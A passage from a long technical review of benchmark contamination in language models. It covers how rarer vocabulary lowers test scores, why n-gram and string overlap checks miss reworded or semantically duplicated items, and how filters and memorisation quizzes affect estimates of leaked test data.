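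White and Arase measured how probable sentences were under each model and how often the grammatical sentence was more probable than the ungrammatical one. For every base model, sentences became less probable as their words became rarer. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 between the sentences with the most frequent words and those with the least frequent. The word frequencies came from wordfreq and not from the models' training data, so this result suggests that wordfreq is a reasonable guide to what is improbable under the models. White and Arase did not measure how much of each sentence occurs in a corpus, so the result does not show whether any of the sentences were in the training data.

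The same sentences could be used to measure overlap. Many are too short for the 50-character search that Xu and colleagues use. The sentence about the gasman, for example, has only 45 characters. The coverage measure in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* would be a better choice. It gives the share of a text's words that belong to some string of at least $N$ words found in the corpus.

A researcher could calculate this for each band with $N$ set to 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the arithmetic is right, the bands should differ clearly for strings of two or three words. For long strings, they should hardly differ, because the value should be close to zero in every band.

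That would cover only overlap that exists before publication. To find out whether rarity affects leaks, the researcher would also have to publish all three versions in the same way and search later crawls for them. People might copy questions about obscure words less often, for example because teachers have less use for them in quizzes.

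## Whether word frequency changes what a test measures

Rarer words can lower a model's score on a test even if the model has never seen any of the questions, so a drop in score doesn't by itself mean that contamination had inflated the original result. Suppose a model gets 92% on a published vocabulary test and 81% on a new version with rarer words. It may have memorised some of the published answers, or it may know the rarer words less well, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

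In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues linked models' accuracy at numerical reasoning to how often terms appeared in the pretraining data. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on questions about rarely mentioned names.

### The same model trained on different text

For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch, ranging from 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters. They trained them on samples of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and, for the smallest models only, OpenWebText. Models of the same size had the same settings and amount of text, up to 60 billion subword tokens, so only the corpus differed. The researchers then tested the models on ten benchmarks without showing them any solved examples.

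To measure how well a corpus's vocabulary matched a benchmark's, they used unigram cross-entropy (UCE), which counts single words and ignores their order:

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_{w \in V_b} Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

Here $V_b$ is the set of distinct words in the benchmark, $Q(w)$ is the word $w$'s share of the benchmark's text, and $P(w)$ is its share of the corpus. A lower value means the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus.

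Suppose a benchmark contains only the words *rock* and *magma*, in equal numbers. In one corpus, *rock* is one word in 1,024 and *magma* is one in 16,384. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 10 and 14, so UCE is the average, 12 bits. In a corpus with more geology, *rock* is just as common but *magma* is one word in 4,096, so its negative logarithm is 12 and UCE falls to 11 bits.

UCE also equals $H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$, where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the benchmark's word distribution and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the corpus's distribution differs from it. The entropy varied by 1.86 bits between benchmarks, so UCE values are comparable only between corpora on the same benchmark.

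The table gives UCE and accuracy on three of the benchmarks for the largest models.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 11.62 bits, 75.1% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |
| SWAG (what happens next) | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |

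The corpus that gave the best result varied by benchmark, but it was always the one with the lowest UCE for that benchmark. Ranking the three corpora by UCE matched their ranking by performance on all nine multiple-choice benchmarks, although the match on MMLU means little because every model scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

Almost every model had seen almost every word in the benchmarks, so the differences did not come from unseen words. The corpora differed in how often they used the benchmarks' words. Each sample of 60 billion tokens contained at least 99.86% of every benchmark's words, counting repeats. Smaller samples of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu contained 94% to 96% of the distinct words, but the missing words made up less than 0.05% of the benchmarks' text.

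### Changing the match within one corpus

Because FineWeb-Edu and C4 differ in subject matter and quality as well as word frequency, the researchers also varied UCE within a single corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu by how much each helped or hurt the match with seven benchmarks, and kept the best 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each subset, repeating each run with three random seeds.

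| Documents kept | DCLM: UCE | DCLM: accuracy | FineWeb-Edu: UCE | FineWeb-Edu: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 | 58.9% | 11.25 | 59.1% |
| 80% | 10.93 | 61.0% | 11.07 | 61.1% |
| 60% | 10.87 | 61.9% | 11.00 | 61.3% |
| 40% | 10.84 | 62.2% | 10.94 | 61.7% |
| 20% | 10.80 | 62.5% | 10.88 | 61.9% |

Accuracy rose with UCE, by 3.6 percentage points across a range of 0.27 bits on DCLM and by 2.7 points across 0.36 bits on FineWeb-Edu. The slopes, about 14 and 8 points per bit, are extrapolations because the subsets spanned much less than one bit.

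Better-written documents alone would not explain the gains. Accuracy showed no consistent trend on four benchmarks that the selection did not target. Larger models trained on documents selected to match a different set of benchmarks scored about 1.7 points lower on the original seven than models trained on random documents.

It is harder to separate words from subject matter. Documents that often use *magma* are usually about geology, so a model trained on more of them will learn facts about volcanoes as well as the word. The slopes therefore don't measure how much a score would fall if the questions used rarer words. As a rough guide, making a tenth of a test's words ten times rarer would raise UCE by 0.33 bits, which corresponds to 4 or 5 points at the DCLM slope. But changing the words would create a new benchmark, and the researchers measured the slope by changing the corpus while keeping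 the benchmarks the same.

### Checking for copied questions

Contamination could produce the same pattern, because a corpus that contains a benchmark's questions will match the benchmark's vocabulary better and may also give the model the answers. The researchers therefore searched samples of up to a million documents from each corpus for 13-grams that also appeared in the benchmarks. The GPT-3 developers had also searched for shared 13-grams.

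For nine of twelve benchmarks, the researchers found that fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any one corpus. The exceptions were BoolQ, SciQ (a set of science questions) and MMLU, whose highest match rates, all in FineWeb-Edu, were 11.25%, 4.91% and 1.39%. The BoolQ matches are less worrying because the model receives the matched passages with the questions anyway. For SciQ and MMLU, the researchers could not rule out that contamination had helped the models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

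They then tested whether matches explained the benefit of selecting documents. A model trained on the best-matched fifth of DCLM had beaten one trained on a random fifth by 4.13 points. Dropping the 161 of 36,934 test items that had a match left the lead almost unchanged at 4.16 points. The researchers also removed the 0.13% of DCLM's 630 million documents that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, then repeated the selection and trained new models. The lead was still 3.40 points.

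A 13-gram search can miss reworded copies, so this result does not rule out every kind of contamination. It is still good evidence that a mismatch between a test's vocabulary and the training text can lower scores even when the test has not leaked.

UCE failed to predict scores on some tests. DCLM had the lowest UCE for BLiMP, the grammar test that White and Arase later adapted, but the model trained on it scored 61.0%, compared with 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu. UCE also did not predict how the models ranked on an arithmetic test and a set of non-English questions, but the models scored close to chance on the arithmetic test, so that result is less informative.

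### Replacing words with synonyms

The most direct way to find out how rarer words affect a score is to change the words in the questions. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) did this in *Lexical Popularity* with four open models, two OLMo and two Pythia. All four are small by current standards, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, but their training corpora can be searched.

They first scored how common the text of each test item was in a model's training data. They split the item into overlapping strings of seven tokens and looked up how often each string occurred. They then gave each string a popularity from 1 to 10 according to the tenth of the distribution in which its count fell, and averaged the results:

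$$\mathrm{IPS}(x) = \frac{1}{|G_x|}\sum_{g \in G_x} \mathrm{popularity}(g)$$

$G_x$ is the set of seven-token strings in item $x$. A nine-token item has three such strings, and if their popularities are 2, 5 and 8, the item's score is 5. For tests with two options, Ruzzetti and colleagues calculated how much more popular the correct option was than the wrong one.

The models did better on the half of the items whose strings were more common in the corpus, by up to 20 percentage points on PIQA and by much less on grammar. This comparison cannot separate the effect of familiar language from that of contamination, because copies of a question in the corpus also make its strings more common.

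The researchers then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet. A language model chose the right sense of each word, and a program picked one of that sense's synonyms at random. The synonyms were mostly less frequent in the training data than the words they replaced. The table shows the results for Pythia 6.9B, with the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Test | Original | With synonyms | Relative loss |
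|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply a passage's last word) | 67.1% | 48.9% | 27% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 75.2% | 62.6% | 17% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 80.0% | 58.0% | 28% |
| WinoGrande (everyday puzzles) | 60.7% | 56.4% | 7% |
| Determiner and noun agreement | 94.5% | 82.2% | 13% |
| Subject and verb agreement | 87.2% | 74.7% | 14% |
| Reflexive pronoun agreement | 74.3% | 66.1% | 11% |
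| Verbs and their objects | 81.2% | 70.8% | 13% |

Across all four models, the relative losses in accuracy were 16% to 27.5% on LAMBADA, PIQA and COPA, 7% to 10% on WinoGrande, and about 11% to 16% on the four grammar tests. Ruzzetti and colleagues report the smallest grammar loss as 6.95%, but the accuracies they list for that test give a loss of 11%.

The paper attributes the small loss on WinoGrande to the test's grammatical component, since the puzzles require working out what a pronoun refers to. Scores also had little room to fall, because guessing would give 50% and three of the four models started at about 60%.

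The drop in accuracy depended on which words changed. On PIQA, new nouns lowered accuracy by about 14% and new verbs by about 8%. On COPA, new verbs lowered it by 15% to 20% and new nouns by 6% to 14%. A plausible reason is that PIQA questions are mostly about objects, while COPA questions are about events.

Some of the synonyms were unnatural or changed the meaning, so the size of these losses is uncertain. "The woman was arrested. She committed assault" became "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault". In a grammar item, *explore that museum* became *search that museum*. In the example from LAMBADA, the last word, apparently the answer, changed from *registration* to *enrollment*, so a model that still predicted *registration* would be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

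The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the new sentences kept their meaning, and about 95% of a sample passed. But they instructed the model not to penalise unusual words, so the check did not measure naturalness. They also did not test people on the altered questions, so it is unclear how much harder these had become for any reader.

Replacing words with synonyms also changes the wording a model may have memorised, so contamination could explain part of the losses. Elazar and colleagues found every COPA item in another open corpus, which makes this a real possibility for that test. Ruzzetti and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation, for example by giving a model the first half of an item and checking whether it reproduced the rest. None of their measures predicted which questions a model would get right, which suggests that word-for-word memorisation was not the main cause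 of the losses.

### The same grammar with rarer words

White and Arase had more control over their words. In FreqBLiMP, the three-band grammar test, each band contains 67,000 sentence pairs built from the same 67 templates. They labelled new words with the properties each template requires, such as whether a noun has a plural or a verb takes an object.

A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence $g$ a higher probability than the ungrammatical sentence $b$, that is, if

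$$\Delta \mathrm{LP} = \log p(g) - \log p(b) > 0$$

Sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer, but accuracy fell only slightly from the most common frequency band to the rarest, by between 0.6 percentage points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 2.6 (Gemma 4 31B). The two results are compatible because a rare noun lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair, so most of its effect cancels out when one sentence's score is subtracted from the other's.

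The average is small, but there are large differences between kinds of sentence. These were clearest when White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared how strongly the models favoured "yes". The table gives averages for six base models.

| What the sentence pair tests | Accuracy with common words | Change with the rarest words |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun a reflexive pronoun can refer to | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
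| Whether a verb can be passive | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
| Whether a verb can omit its object | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Whether a verb can mean "cause to do" | 93.1% | −9.2 points |
| Whether a pronoun's gender fits the noun | 97.9% | −8.5 points |
| Verb agreement with a distracting noun nearby | 82.3% | +5.0 points |

The large losses are in pairs that require knowledge of a particular word. Telling the acceptable "Splicers weren't readjusted" from the unacceptable "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that *flounce* does not take an object. The item "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself" requires knowing that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun and also taking *songster* to be male.

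Agreement is different because the words' endings usually show whether they match. A model can reject *these reformist* without knowing what a reformist is. Rare words sometimes even helped, probably because the common words they replaced were easy to misread. In "The man bags", for instance, *bags* is more familiar as a noun than as a verb.

Set phrases do not seem to explain the results either. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The share of pairs absent from it rose from 17.7% in the common band to 86.3% in the rarest, but average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

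People also had trouble with the rarest words. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the 67 templates. On the eight templates where the models' performance had declined, the speakers' accuracy, excluding "cannot decide" answers, fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. "Cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and over half the time the speakers said this was because they did not know a word. On three templates where the models' performance had held steady, the speakers' accuracy stayed at about 98%.

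Some of the models' losses therefore come from questions many readers could not answer. When the researchers kept only pairs on which at least two speakers had chosen the intended sentence, the models' average loss on the eight templates fell from 6.7 points to 4.2. A minimum word frequency is supposed to prevent this problem.

### Choosing words by their count in the training corpus

The Zipf values in FreqBLiMP come from a general frequency list, so they only approximate how often a word appeared in each model's training data. *LongTail-Swap* counts words in the models' training corpora, which contained 10 million or 100 million words. It groups nouns and verbs by count, from a single occurrence up to more than 512, and excludes rare words that have much more common inflected forms.

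The test of word meaning starts with two sentences whose key words are about equally frequent, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea". Swapping *cat* and *boat* gives two wrong sentences, and the model should assign a higher probability to each original than to its altered version. A model that always gave the sentence with *cat* a higher probability would get one comparison right and one wrong. Similar tests swap inflected forms, such as *sleep* and *sleeping*, or singular and plural nouns that must agree with another word.

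The researchers also checked that seeing a word once gave enough information to answer. They replaced the key word with the invented word *blick* and showed Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, one training sentence that had contained the original word. They kept an item only if the larger model could then tell which sentence used *blick* correctly.

The table shows how far accuracy fell, on average, between the most frequent words and the rarest.

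| What the test requires | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Correct inflected form | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

Performance on agreement dropped least with rarer words, as in FreqBLiMP, and it had no clear relationship with frequency for the models trained on 100 million words. These models have only about 125 million parameters, and the rarest words occurred once in their training data. The same words will occur many thousands of times in a large model's training data, so its performance should drop much less. Even the small models scored above chance on the meaning of words that occurred only once in their training data.

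Putting a training sentence that contained the tested word before the test sentence raised accuracy on the meanings of the rarest words by about 5 points, so part of the difficulty was that the models had not retained information from their training data. Models trained on the larger corpus also learned a word with a given count better, probably because they had learned more about the words around it. Even an exact count in the training data is therefore only a rough measure of how well a model has learned a word.

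Frequency also affected comparisons between models. Among models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst scores on word meaning was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most common. A test of rare words may therefore distinguish models that score similarly on common ones.

### Why the losses differ so much

Together, these experiments suggest that a word's rarity matters most when the answer depends on something a model can learn only from texts that use that word, such as its meaning or, for a verb, whether it takes an object. Rarity matters much less when the answer follows from a regular pattern and the form of the words shows how to apply it.

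The results on agreement seem to conflict. Starting from BLiMP, Ruzzetti and colleagues found relative losses of 11% to 16%, while White and Arase, who also started from it, found almost none. This is most likely because random synonyms can spoil the contrast between the two sentences, whereas White and Arase checked that each new word suited its template. They also tested newer and mostly larger models. The small losses they found are the better guide to how rare words affect agreement.

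Replacing *garrulous* with a rarer word in a vocabulary test makes the test harder, so lower scores are expected, but the question still tests vocabulary. In a science test, a rarer word can change what the question measures. Suppose an author changes *sweating* to *diaphoretic* in a question about why a sweating runner cools down. A model that can explain evaporation may now fail because it cannot interpret *diaphoretic*, so the question partly tests vocabulary.

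### Comparing matched items in several bands

An author can estimate the effect of vocabulary by writing matched items in several frequency bands and reporting the score for each band separately. The items should follow the same template and differ only in the frequency of the chosen words. To look for contamination as well, the author needs new items with common words, not just new items with rare ones. If $A$ is accuracy, the total fall from the old test to the new rare items is

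$$A_{\text{old, common}} - A_{\text{new, rare}} = \big(A_{\text{old, common}} - A_{\text{new, common}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{new, common}} - A_{\text{new, rare}}\big)$$

If the new items are unpublished, the model has not seen them. Leaked questions can then contribute only to the score difference between old and new items that use common words. The score difference between new items with common words and new items with rare words shows the effect of vocabulary.

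Results from White and Arase show that rarer words can lower scores, although the study was not trying to measure contamination. The base models averaged 79.7% on the original BLiMP, 77.5% on new sentences with common words and 76.0% on new sentences with the rarest words. Comparing only the original and rarest versions would show a fall of 3.7 points, but only 1.5 of those points came from rarer words. The other 2.2 came from replacing the old sentences with new ones of similar frequency.

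Those 2.2 points may not be due to contamination. The native speakers rated the new common-word sentences less natural than the originals, at 3.28 against 4.21 on a five-point scale for the templates where models' scores had fallen. A lower score on new items can count as evidence of contamination only if those items are as natural and as difficult as the old ones.

The method needs one adjustment for tests like MORFES, because a model may recall the answers for common words from ordinary text even if the test items are unpublished. A lower score on rare words may then mean that the model could no longer rely on recall, which is what the comparison is meant to detect, or that it knew too little about the words. When the pattern is regular, adding a band of invented words helps to distinguish between these explanations.

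People should also answer a sample of items from each frequency band. If their scores fall on rarer words as the models' scores do, the rare items are harder or more ambiguous for everyone.

Each band also needs enough items. At about 77% accuracy, the difference between two bands of 1,000 independent items each would have a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points. Detecting a 1.5-point fall would take at least 6,000 items per band, and more if many items share a template. An author with only a few hundred items can detect only large effects, and would do better to compare two widely separated bands than to divide the items among three or four.

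## What overlap checks miss

Choosing words by frequency and searching for shared n-grams both address only a test's wording, but a model can learn an answer from text that is worded differently. A web page might ask readers to pick a synonym for *garrulous* from *chatty*, *starving*, *cautious* and *ashen*. This is nearly the same question as the one in the vocabulary test, but no n-gram check would connect them because *garrulous* is the only important word they share. If pages like this are common and raise scores, a test author who controls only strings will not prevent the increase.

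*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) was an early demonstration that overlap checks can miss reworded test items. According to a summary by Angulo and colleagues, the reworded items got past n-gram filters, and training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. These items were added to the training set deliberately, so the result doesn't show how much accidental rewording affects scores.

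### Searching for meaning

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for accidental semantic duplicates of test items. They call a training text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it is enough to solve the test item. Semantic duplicates include rewordings, problems with a different story but the same solution, and broader problems that contain the test problem as a special case.

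For example, one problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Olmo 3's training data contains an exercise to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting every 0 as +1 and every 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the same method solves both.

The researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. They turned every text and test item into an embedding, here a list of numbers that summarises a whole passage, and found the texts with the most similar embeddings to each item's. Because similarity is only a rough guide to duplication, Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 candidates per item from each of five datasets, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those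 it flagged. On a similarity scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, almost no candidates below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Checking only the closest text to each problem would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

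Spiesberger and colleagues consider these shares lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates that they had labelled by hand. But the first judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. With hundreds of candidates per item, that error rate would give nearly every item a false duplicate, so the shares depend heavily on how well the second judge caught these mistakes.

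They also sorted a sample of confirmed pairs by how the training text differed from the test item.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
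| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Copies, rewordings and translations make up less than a third of the pairs for either test. Most of the others are different problems with the same solution, and it is debatable whether all of these count as contamination. One MBPP item asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function in C. Any large collection of code will contain something like that, and a model that learns from it has learned some programming, much as a model can legitimately learn *garrulous* from a dictionary. The 100% figure for MBPP is therefore partly due to how ordinary its problems are.

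Translations were rare in both tests. One was a Python snippet with a Chinese comment containing the instruction to sort a dictionary by value. An English n-gram check cannot match a translated question, but a developer who machine-translates a corpus can check the originals before translating them. Translation is less of a problem for tests of words because it usually replaces the tested word. A Spanish version of the *garrulous* question would test a Spanish adjective, and a translated Greek inflection item would lose the Greek form.

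### How much the standard checks remove

The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the percentage of duplicate pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared strings of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
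| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo developers had already decontaminated their data, which may have removed some of the easy matches before the search began. On a raw crawl, the checks would probably remove a larger share. But they were not designed to detect different problems that use the same algorithm, and more than 99% of the MBPP pairs passed all of them.

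The search also found at least 49.5% of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this. Searching Common Crawl would not have revealed these copies, because test items can also be in the datasets that developers use to train a model after pretraining.

### Training on duplicates

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both. MuSR is a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from logical outlines, so they created duplicates by having a model write a new story around the same outline. They had models reword the ZebraLogic and MBPP items, and also write new solutions for MBPP. The training examples included step-by-step reasoning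 by Claude Opus 4.5.

The table gives accuracy first on the half whose duplicates the model had seen and then on the other half.

| Extra training | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% (all items) | 36.9% (all items) | 46.4% (all items) |
| Exact copies | 87.9%, 87.3% | 48.4%, 43.4% | 63.0%, 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8%, 86.2% | 39.2%, 36.2% | 55.1%, 53.6% |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | 68.6% (all items) | 22.9% (all items) | 48.8% (all items) |

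On MuSR, reworded stories helped about as much as exact copies, and the model improved just as much on mysteries it hadn't seen in either form. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles made almost no difference. On MBPP, the gain of 7.2 points on the unseen half is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The researchers call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related tests. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related tests is weak. For MuSR, the comparison test was True Detective, another set of mysteries, and the score stayed at about 28%. But guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the comparison test consists of science questions. For MBPP, accuracy on the comparison test, HumanEval, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which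 looks more like a general improvement in basic programming.

The experiment also does not show that duplication itself caused the MuSR gain. The similar texts that failed to help were the closest ones in Olmo 3's data, which contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. A better comparison would use new mysteries from the same generator that duplicate no test item. If those helped just as much, the gain would have come from practice with this kind of puzzle and from Claude's example of how to reason about it.

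Another experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was higher with duplicates than without them, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B. Part of the Olmo 3 difference arose because accuracy without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

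These effects are large, but the experiment may have used a higher share of duplicates than real pretraining data contains. If 4 in 10,000 texts duplicated each of MBPP's 257 test problems, duplicates would make up about a tenth of the corpus, unless many texts duplicated several problems at once. MuSR also had no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The result shows that accidental duplicates could inflate a score considerably, but not how much they have inflated any published score.

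### Five routes to an inflated score

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination into five types by the information that reaches the model, which makes it easier to see where word choice matters. The table applies these types to a vocabulary test.

| Information that reaches the model | Type | Example for a vocabulary test | Effect of choosing rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test item, in any wording | Direct | A quiz site copies or rewords the question | Little, once the item is online |
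| The text behind the item | Derivative | The dictionary entry the author used | Some, because fewer texts use the word |
| A later outcome | Temporal | A dictionary adds a new slang word after the author has asked models to guess its meaning | Little |
| The pattern of the items | Distributional | Thousands of synonym questions about other words | Little, because the format stays the same |
| The answer, found during the test | Acquired | The model looks the word up online | None, and a rare word may be easier to search for |

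Exposure counts as direct contamination, rather than derivative, if keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented it. Reworded and translated copies are therefore direct contamination, even though string checks miss them. Secrecy doesn't prevent the other kinds of exposure, which need different remedies, such as testing on events after the model's training cutoff or cutting off internet access during the test.

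Choosing words by frequency therefore mainly affects the derivative route, mostly in tests of word forms, where any sentence containing the tested form can supply the answer. It can also weaken a pattern that is a stock phrase.

To measure the effect of a familiar pattern, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance changes that should not affect the ability being tested, such as new names or numbers, and reporting scores with and without them. For most tests, swapping in rarer words would not be such a change.

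The types can be difficult to apply. Two outside coders assessed published evaluations using a disclosure form based on the types, and their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 41 documents in the audit addressed all five types.

### Source texts

Speech recognition provides a clear case of derivative contamination. The Common Voice dataset contains recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, many of them from Wikipedia. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched Wikipedia for the 32,796 sentences in Common Voice's English development and test sets. They found 10,388, nearly a third, word for word in articles that are also in the Pile. A speech recogniser built on a language model trained on the Pile may therefore be able to predict the rest of a test sentence before processing the audio for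 it.

A string search found the overlap here because the test had copied its source exactly. But Tseng and colleagues could not efficiently find sentences with small differences, such as *for more than one hundred* instead of *for over one hundred*.

Vocabulary tests can overlap with pretraining data through dictionaries. If an author writes a question about *garrulous* from the dictionary definition "excessively talkative", the source text is in almost every large corpus. The definition and the question may share only two words, so an n-gram check will not link them. Choosing a rarer word does not solve this, because dictionaries list rare words too. Dictionary entries and word lists probably make up a larger share of a very rare word's occurrences online, so a model's training data may contain its definition more often relative to its ordinary uses.

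A dictionary entry in the pretraining data is a problem only if the score is meant to show that a model can work out meanings from context. In that case, the entry supplies the answer, and the author needs to use invented words or give existing words new senses.

### Questions too short to search for

Questions in word tests are often too short for a 13-gram check, and shorter n-grams tend to match pretraining data by chance.

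*Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) checked for overlap between its models' training data, which had 1.22 billion words, and EusProficiency, a set of 5,169 questions from official Basque language exams. Half of the questions have four words or fewer, and the contamination rate depended almost entirely on the length of the n-grams.

| Length of the n-gram | Contamination rate |
|---|---|
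| 1 word | 99.7% |
| 3 words | 34.1% |
| 4 words | 6.4% |
| 6 words | 0.6% |

A manual check found no questions together with their answers, so the high rates for short n-grams probably came from chance matches. Searching for six-word strings avoids most chance matches, but only about a quarter of the questions are long enough to contain one.

A larger corpus makes the problem worse. Ten trillion words is about 8,000 times as much text as Etxaniz and colleagues used, so many more four-word strings would turn up by chance. The author would need to check longer strings, but the questions are too short to contain them.

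An overlap check can instead ignore word order and search for all the words of an item close together. *Garrulous*, *talkative*, *hungry*, *careful* and *pale* will rarely occur within a few words of each other unless somebody has copied the question. The check still misses copies that replace the options with synonyms.

### Filters that favour leaked pages

A search of an unfiltered crawl can also underestimate how much leaked text a model will see. Developers often score web pages with a small model trained to recognise good writing or educational content, and keep the highest-scoring pages. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of open French and English models, reports that such filters tend to give leaked benchmark items very high scores. This is unsurprising, since a clear question with a correct answer looks like good educational text.

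The more text a filter discards, the more it can increase the share of leaked text in a corpus. For their English data, Godey and colleagues selected the top-scoring tenth of documents, which held 651 billion of about 4.7 trillion tokens. If such a filter kept every leaked page, the share of leaked text would rise about sevenfold. The number of leaked pages would stay the same, but training on a fixed number of tokens could repeat each one more often. The sevenfold increase is an upper limit because a filter may also discard leaked pages.

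More leaked text does not guarantee a much better score. The same team deliberately continued training some models on a mix that included benchmark test sets. The models became competitive with others of their size, even on benchmarks that were not in the mix. But even when test sets made up as much as 75% of the mix, the models beat other open models by only a moderate margin.

Developers can reduce the effect of filtering by running the overlap check on the filtered corpus and comparing the overlap rate with the rate before filtering. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the filter or the final data.

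### A quiz on queer slang

For closed models, outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in the output. One method is to show the model a sentence from a test along with slightly altered versions and ask which is the original. If the model keeps choosing correctly, it has probably seen the sentence before.

Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, used this method on SLANG-Q, a set of 1,024 sentences containing queer slang. They searched examples from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, for a lexicon of 118 terms. The search found 3,184 sentences, but in 58% of them the term had an unrelated meaning, because people mostly use words like *bear*, *tea* and *drag* in their everyday senses. Matching single words can therefore count a lot of text unrelated to the test.

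The quiz used 100 sentences, each with four altered versions written by GPT-5.5. Models tend to prefer some answer positions regardless of content, so the researchers first ran a round with only altered versions to find the positions each model avoided. They then put the original sentences in those positions. The quiz gives a range for the share of sentences the model appears to have memorised.

| Model | Estimated share memorised |
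|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3–62.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.8–17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5–15.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% |

The test asked the models to define each term, and all four scored 0.85 or 0.86 on a measure of how similar their definitions were to reference definitions. If memorising the sentences helped, Claude should have done much better than Qwen. Denitto and Savoldi point out that recognising a sentence does not give a model the answer, because they took the reference definitions from other sources. Claude had probably seen many of the items, but not necessarily with the answers.

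The similar scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the similarity score barely changes when definitions are wrong. When Claude received only the term, the researchers judged 70% of a sample of its definitions correct. When it also received an example sentence and a prompt about queer slang, they judged 100% correct, but the similarity score rose only from 0.85 to 0.86. The score could have missed a benefit from memorisation in the same way.

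The quiz can also falsely indicate exposure, since a model might pick the original because it sounds more natural than a machine-altered version. It can miss exposure if the model learned from a page without memorising the wording. *Apertus* describes models trained with an objective that discourages memorisation, which largely prevented word-for-word recall even of text they had seen 128 times. Tests that rely on exact wording may not detect exposure in such models.

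### Likelihood and item order

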